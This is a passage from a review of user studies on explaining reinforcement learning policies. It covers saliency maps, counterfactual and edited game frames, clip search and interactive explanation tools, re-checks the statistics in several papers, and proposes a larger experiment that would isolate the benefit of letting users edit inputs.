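The three claims in Atrey and colleagues' survey that came with experiments are encouraging. Two are from Annasamy and Sycara, whose visualisations suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions. When they placed an extra pellet beside its usual path, the agent went past without eating it. Their Space Invaders agent preferred to shoot from the far left, which cleared a triangular formation of ships. When they turned the triangle upside down, the agent repeated this strategy and failed.

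Rupprecht and colleagues generated screens of the submarine game Seaquest that maximised the Q-value of each action. Many showed the oxygen almost gone, even for actions other than going up. They inferred that the agent had not learned to surface for air, and in further games suffocation was the main cause of death. That supports their inference, but it comes from observing ordinary play. Setting the oxygen level by hand and checking whether the submarine rose would have tested directly whether the agent responds to low oxygen.

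The Pong studies show that the agent needs the opponent's paddle to play well, but they did not include a similar test of whether it follows that paddle's position. In an interface that allowed edits, a user could pause as the ball approached and move only the opponent's paddle, placing it well above the ball in all four of the frames that such agents usually receive. An agent that follows the opponent's paddle should then move up, while one that follows the ball should carry on as before. Repeating this at several heights would show how much the agent relies on each object, and whether it switches to following the ball when the paddle is far enough from it.

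## Whether exploring inputs helps people understand a policy

The people who ran the tests in the previous section knew the games well and could rewrite them. Most users of an explanation interface have less knowledge and less time, and an accurate explanation is of no use to them if they can't apply it. Studies with human participants have measured four different things:

- whether people can predict what the agent will do in a new situation
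- whether they can find its faults
- whether they get better results when they work with it
- whether they feel satisfied with the explanation, or trust the agent more

How well people can predict a policy doesn't always match how much they trust it or how satisfied they are with an explanation of it. Someone who learns that a self-driving car brakes late for cyclists can predict its behaviour and knows when to take over, but will probably trust it less. A fluent but false explanation may satisfy people without helping them predict what the car will do.

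### Predicting what the agent will do

Asking people to predict what a policy will do is the most direct test of whether they understand it, but few studies include such a test. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* includes one. Its participants, recruited through the online marketplace Mechanical Turk, watched ten clips of an agent moving through a grid of rooms. One group saw random clips from ordinary runs, another saw the moments when the agent was most certain of its action, and a third saw clips that began after a separate program had steered the agent somewhere unusual.

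Everyone then saw the agent start in a different room. In one task, they picked which of three videos showed what the agent actually did next, so random guessing would be right a third of the time. In the other, they predicted whether the agent would reach its goal.

Clips from unusual places led to better scores than the other two kinds on only one of the two tasks, a modest result given that only those clips showed the agent in the test room. The two false continuations also came from policies that the researchers had designed to behave in visibly different ways.

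In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) asked participants a slightly easier question about what an agent relies on. They trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents: one with the ordinary game reward, one that earned points only for power pills, and one that lost extra points when a ghost caught it. The 133 online participants watched a short video summary of each agent and chose up to three objects they thought mattered most to its strategy, gaining points for right choices and losing them for wrong ones.

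Some summaries showed random moments from the agent's play, and others showed moments when the choice of action mattered most, as measured by a large gap between the best and second-best Q-values. Half the participants also saw a green saliency map over the video.

| Moments in the summary | Average score without saliency map | Average score with saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.50 | 0.73 |
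| Important | 2.50 | 2.55 |

Choosing important moments clearly helped, with or without the maps. The maps didn't help significantly, and may have done harm when the moments were random. Huber and colleagues tested only whether the maps raised the score, and got a p-value of 0.965. A test for a difference in either direction would give about 0.07, with lower scores when the maps were shown.

One hint that the maps helped came from people who saw important moments. Those with maps described the agents' strategies somewhat better (2.13 against 1.50, p = 0.088), mainly because more of them noticed that the agents attended to the area around Ms. Pac-Man. But fewer than a third of the reasons people gave for their answers mentioned the green highlighting.

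This fits earlier work that Huber and colleagues review. Teams led by Iyer and by Anderson asked people to predict a reinforcement learning agent's next action and found no clear advantage for saliency maps. Maps did help people predict the output of image classifiers, but people were still right only about 60% of the time. None of these maps let people change the input, for example by moving a ghost, to see what the agent would do.

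### Finding its faults

The best evidence that changed inputs help people understand a policy comes from Olson and colleagues. They showed two Space Invaders agents to 60 people who weren't experts in machine learning. One agent couldn't see its own ship. After playing the game for five minutes, participants watched a video of each agent and said which one was malfunctioning.

Participants then worked through 20 screenshots, ten from each agent. Each screenshot appeared beside a second frame in which the agent would act differently, with the differences highlighted. Half the participants saw generated frames, and the other half saw the nearest suitable frames from recorded play. For each screenshot, participants noted which objects the agent seemed to pay attention to. Finally, they saw a chart of their own answers and chose again which agent they thought was faulty.

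| Changed frames | Correct before | Correct after | "Can't tell" before | "Can't tell" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 17 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 3 | 1 |
| Retrieved from recordings | 19 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 2 | 7 |

In the group with generated frames, 60% also identified the exact fault afterwards, up from none before. Guessing among the four options would be right 25% of the time.

With the retrieved frames, correct answers fell from 63% to 47%, which contradicts Olson and colleagues' statement at one point that both kinds of frame significantly helped people spot the faulty agent. The important comparison is between the two groups' final answers, 27 correct against 14. By Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand studies.

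The more realistic frames did not make better explanations here. In a separate test, people rated the realism of real game frames at 4.97 out of 6 and of generated frames at 4.00. But the retrieved frames, which were all real, confused people because they often differed from the original in too many ways.

The result has two limitations. The fault suited the method, because the generated frames never moved the ship. Participants could also click on a screenshot to replay the previous three steps, but they could not choose what changed, because the researchers had selected every frame in advance. The study therefore supports showing people well-chosen changes, but it did not test whether they would choose good ones themselves.

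The second study in *ASQ-IT* let people investigate by searching recordings instead of editing inputs. Thirteen graduate students had to work out what made a simulated highway car switch policies. In the main task, the car began trying to hit other cars whenever it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen. Eight students used drop-down menus to search for clips. The other five could watch up to 40 clips selected by HIGHLIGHTS, the same kind of algorithm that chose the important moments in Huber and colleagues' study.

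The students first guessed the trigger after seeing two example clips, then used their system to check. The exact trigger earned 3 points, a list of guesses that included it earned 2, and a partly correct guess earned 1. The average score rose from 1.0 to 1.88 for students who could search and fell from 2.0 to 1.4 for those with the fixed clips. The scoring explains part of that fall, because the final answer had to be a single guess and so could not earn 2 points.

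Four of the eight searchers finished with the exact trigger, compared with one of the five clip watchers. If the two systems were equally good, luck alone would produce a split at least this favourable to searching about three times in ten.

The students' methods are more informative than their scores. One searcher looked for clips with the car in lane 2 and above another car, then above another car in any lane, and then checked the lane 2 condition by itself. This amounts to changing one input at a time using recordings, which the clip watchers couldn't do. Three of them identified the right trigger but then replaced it with a vaguer one. One said that a hundred more videos of the same behaviour wouldn't help, because the point was to find a counterexample.

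The comparison gave searching an advantage, because the trigger was a combination of two menu items. Three of the eight searchers proposed other kinds of triggers, such as the car's speed or changing lanes.

Wu and colleagues tested how well the seven developers among their 14 participants could find faults. In each of the two tasks, driving and StarCraft II, the researchers replaced the agent's decision with a different one at ten time steps. The developers had to report anything abnormal, once using LangXRL and once using a baseline that printed explanations as plain text.

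In the driving task, seven developers each looked for ten planted faults, so there were 70 chances to find one. With LangXRL they found 61, or 87.1%. Wu and colleagues report 66.2% for the baseline, which can't be a share of 70, because 46 faults would be 65.7% and 47 would be 67.1%. They don't explain the mismatch. An error of one percentage point wouldn't change the conclusion, but it makes the other figures harder to trust.

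The false-report rate also needs correcting. The developers made 94 reports with LangXRL, 33 of which did not identify planted faults. Other practitioners judged 27 of those 33 to be genuine errors by the agent, leaving six false reports. Wu and colleagues define the rate as a share of all reported decisions, which gives 6 of 94, or 6.4%. The 18.2% they publish is 6 of 33. The baseline's 30.7% may have the same problem, but they don't give the counts behind it.

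A deeper problem with planting faults by overriding decisions is that it can leave a clue that a real fault wouldn't. One developer explained that StarCraft II agents with little health left usually hide, so if LangXRL highlighted low health and the unit attacked anyway, something had gone wrong. The highlighting presumably came from the policy, while the attack came from the experimenters. If a car had learned to ignore pedestrians, LangXRL would highlight something else and the car would act accordingly. Training a faulty agent, as Olson and colleagues did, is therefore a fairer test.

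### Working with the agent

Wu and colleagues tested whether explanations helped people cooperate with the agents by having each of the 14 participants control one agent with a keyboard while the policies controlled the others. Each person played ten episodes of each task. In the driving task, people reached their destination without a collision in 90.3% of episodes after using LangXRL and in 68.4% after using the baseline. In StarCraft II, their teams won 65.2% of battles after using LangXRL and 51.5% after using the baseline.

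The abstract of the same paper reports improvements of 25.1% for driving and 16.9% for StarCraft II, but neither figure follows from the results. The actual differences are 21.9 and 13.7 percentage points, or relative improvements of about 32% and 27%.

Even the larger figures would be hard to interpret. Every participant used both systems, but Wu and colleagues don't say in which order. If the plain text usually came first, participants had more practice with the keyboard and the map before using LangXRL. Participants also did the driving themselves, so their scores depended on their driving skill as well as on how well they anticipated the other cars. Wu and colleagues report no significance tests.

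A person riding in a self-driving car has a different job, which is to notice when the policy is about to fail and step in. After using LangXRL, one participant believed that the policy always ignored a bicycle coming from the right, and planned to be very careful when using it. A passenger would need to know this if it is true. Putting a bicycle on the right in several scenes, then on the left, would have tested the belief, but Wu and colleagues don't report that anyone tried.

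People may have to choose an agent before deciding when to rely on it. Huber and colleagues showed participants pairs of their Ms. Pac-Man agents and paid a bonus for picking the one that scored higher. Participants who saw random moments of play got an average of 1.63 of the three choices right, barely above the 1.5 expected by chance, while those who saw important moments got 2.1 right. Adding saliency maps raised the share of correct choices from 54% to 65% with random moments, which was not quite significant (p = 0.062), and gave no significant gain with important moments.

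A score for right choices may not capture how professionals use an agent's advice. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues built an interface around a reinforcement learning policy that recommends treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They watched 24 intensive-care clinicians use it on real patient cases. Explanations generally made the clinicians more confident in the system, but the clinicians often followed some parts of a recommendation and rejected or delayed others. Sivaraman and colleagues call this negotiation.

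A clinician treating sepsis might accept the fluids a policy recommends but hold off on a drug until the next blood test. An interface that lets the clinician change the test result and see whether the recommendation changes would seem useful for this decision. It would be hard to show that it improved decisions, though, because patients with sepsis can do badly even with the best treatment, so there is no simple way to tell whether a decision was correct.

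### Satisfaction and trust

The study with the highest ratings also had the weakest test of understanding. In it, Mishra and colleagues compared PolicyExplainer, which displays its rules as charts, with an interface that answers the same questions in text. Ten computer science students with little or no experience of reinforcement learning viewed nine explanations of the Taxi agent in each interface. All ten gave PolicyExplainer 6 or 7 out of 7 for being easy to understand, increasing their trust in the agent and being easy to process mentally. They rated the text interface much lower.

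On average, the students spent 40 to 59 seconds on each PolicyExplainer explanation, depending on the type of question, compared with 56 to 98 seconds on the text. Several gave up on the text, so the averages aren't strictly comparable. A trial ended when the student claimed to have understood, and nobody checked whether they had. This is a serious gap for PolicyExplainer in particular, because its decision tree can produce a rule that includes an input the policy doesn't use, and students would presumably have found such a rule just as clear and reassuring.

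The baseline was also weak. It used one long sentence to list every condition under which the agent took an action, and Mishra and colleagues expected people to struggle with it. Users could question both systems, so the result favours charts over long sentences but does not show whether asking questions helps.

Mishra and colleagues also worked with three HIV researchers, who were similarly positive about the version that recommends drugs. A visualisation expert operated the interface for them, so their comments don't show whether they could have used it alone. One researcher noticed that similar patients formed clusters and took this as a sign that the agent had learned to give them the same drugs. Another wanted confidence values instead of Q-values.

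The ratings in Wu and colleagues' study are more mixed, which makes them more believable. On a seven-point scale, LangXRL received a median rating of 5.0 for giving enough detail about the agent's reasoning, compared with 3.0 for the plain text, and 5.5 for consistency with the agent's behaviour, compared with 4.0. But the plain text scored slightly higher for being easy to understand, 5.0 against 4.5, and Wu and colleagues attribute this to LangXRL's extra components for exploring the history. If their task results hold up, people did better with LangXRL even though they found it slightly harder to understand.

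Trust is only useful if it goes up and down for good reasons. In the debugging study in *ASQ-IT*, six of the eight students who searched for clips changed their confidence in a way the evidence justified. Two became more confident after confirming the right trigger, and four became less confident after seeing clips that didn't fit or realising they hadn't found the exact answer. Three of the clip watchers also became less confident, but this was because they couldn't find the clips they needed. At least one searcher, however, became more confident in an answer that was only partly right.

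Counterfactuals could make that mistake more common. *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) presents a method for finding earlier actions that would have prevented a failure. Gajcin and Dusparic note that user studies of counterfactuals outside reinforcement learning have given ambiguous results, and that counterfactuals may have increased false confidence in some studies. Their example suggests how this could happen. After a crash, an interface might correctly state that the car would have been safe one lane to the left. But if another vehicle was blocking that lane, the car could not have got there, and a user who doesn't know this will learn the wrong lesson.

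Gajcin and Dusparic look for changes the agent could have made, and they judge explanations by whether people can diagnose a failure and correct it. This is a more demanding standard than asking people to rate the explanations, since people can feel they understand a failure without being able to prevent the next one.

### Knowing what to change

When an interface allows any edit, users have to think of useful ones themselves. Wu and colleagues found that some participants didn't know how to use LangXRL's editing function effectively. In long episodes, participants often didn't know which entries to start with, and Wu and colleagues think this confusion lowered the system's ratings.

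This is unsurprising given the number of possible edits. If each of the last ten time steps lists 20 entries, a user can change any of 200 single entries or 19,900 pairs, even before choosing the new values. Users may need to change pairs because some inputs have no effect when changed alone. For example, when the car that brakes for either a pedestrian or a red light faces both, it still brakes if only one is removed.

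Wu and colleagues propose a layered interface as a remedy. The top layer would show only the most influential factors, and each edit would add a branch to a tree, which would help users keep track of what they had already tried. The top layer is less promising, because LangXRL's influence scores can miss those pairs.

Search menus are easier to learn, but they don't remove the problem. In the first study in *ASQ-IT*, 40 people with no training in logic spent about ten minutes on instructions and then answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which query would produce a given video. The researchers excluded two people who finished unusually quickly. On four of the six questions, about 90% of the rest answered correctly, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Most errors came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or ignoring the condition on what should happen during the clip.

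The participants had learned the query language, which is necessary for understanding the agent but not sufficient. They rated the system's efficiency as about neutral. Many wanted fewer options, but many also wanted to control the car's speed and its distance from other cars, which would add options.

One student in the debugging study set the clip to end in lane 1, to challenge the car and perhaps make it crash. The experimenter had to explain that the system finds only clips in which the car does what the query describes, so it can't show the car failing to reach lane 1. Setting a challenge is a natural way to investigate a policy, but it requires a simulator or observations that the user can edit.

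Another way to prevent aimless exploration is to give users a procedure to follow. After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI) adapts a debriefing method that the US Army uses after exercises. The user reviews an agent's behaviour in stages, stating what should happen, noting what did happen, considering why, and recording what they learned. In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) compared people who followed this process with people who assessed the same agent without it. The first group found significantly more of the agent's bugs and made fewer false reports relative to correct ones. On average, they were almost six times as likely to find a given bug.

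That study was about reviewing an agent's behaviour, so it doesn't show that the procedure would work for editing inputs, but the procedure would be easy to adapt. Before each edit, the interface could prompt the user to write down what they think the policy depends on and what it will do after the change. If two theories predict the same result, as with the two distance readings in an earlier section, the user will have a reason to look for an edit that distinguishes them.

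Huber and colleagues' results suggest that an interface could also guide users by opening at a moment when the choice of action matters. Their participants gained more from well-chosen moments than from any highlighting. Users would have fewer time steps to consider, but a fault can easily lie in a moment that the agent treats as unimportant. For example, a self-driving car that ignores a pedestrian may value all its actions equally just before hitting that person.

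### Isolating the effect of interaction

None of these reinforcement learning studies shows that exploring inputs is better than being shown the same information. LangXRL differed from its baseline in how it generated explanations, what it displayed and whether users could edit anything, and any of these differences could have produced the gains. In the *ASQ-IT* study, students who searched for clips saw different clips from those who didn't, so the searchers may have benefited from seeing better clips rather than from choosing them.

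Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) made a cleaner comparison outside reinforcement learning in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*. They gave 199 people different interfaces for understanding an algorithm that decides university admissions. Some interfaces were static, while others let people change an applicant's details and watch the decision change. The interactive ones improved people's understanding of the algorithm but took more time. People's trust in the decisions did not depend on the interface or on how well they understood the algorithm.

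This benefit probably carries over to policies only in part. An admissions decision depends on a short list of details about one applicant, and a user can change most of them separately. A driving policy's input is a history of linked observations, so a careless edit produces a scene that could never occur.

An experiment that isolates interaction would use one policy, one kind of explanation and three groups of people:

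1. People in the first group edit the observations themselves and see how the policy responds.
2. Each person in the second group watches a replay of the edits and responses of someone in the first.
3. People in the third group see the same number of edits, chosen by an algorithm.

The first two groups receive identical information, so any difference between them comes from controlling the edits. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether people or the algorithm choose more informative edits. A fourth group could edit under a guided procedure, to show how much of any failure in the first group comes from not knowing what to try.

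All the groups should have the same time, because interactive explanations take longer and extra time alone could improve people's answers. A second version of the study without a time limit would show whether people use the extra time well.

The policy should have a known fault acquired in training, such as braking for a shadow that usually accompanies pedestrians. Participants would first predict its actions in new scenes, including some with a pedestrian but no shadow and some with the shadow but no pedestrian. They would then name the fault, and next ride in the simulated car and decide when to take over. Finally, they would rate their satisfaction and trust, and the researchers would compare these ratings with how well each person did on the earlier tasks.

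The groups would have to be much larger than those in most of the studies above. Suppose each person either finds the fault or doesn't, and the true success rates are 66% in one group and 87% in the other, roughly the difference that Wu and colleagues reported in their study of seven developers. An experiment would need about 63 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.
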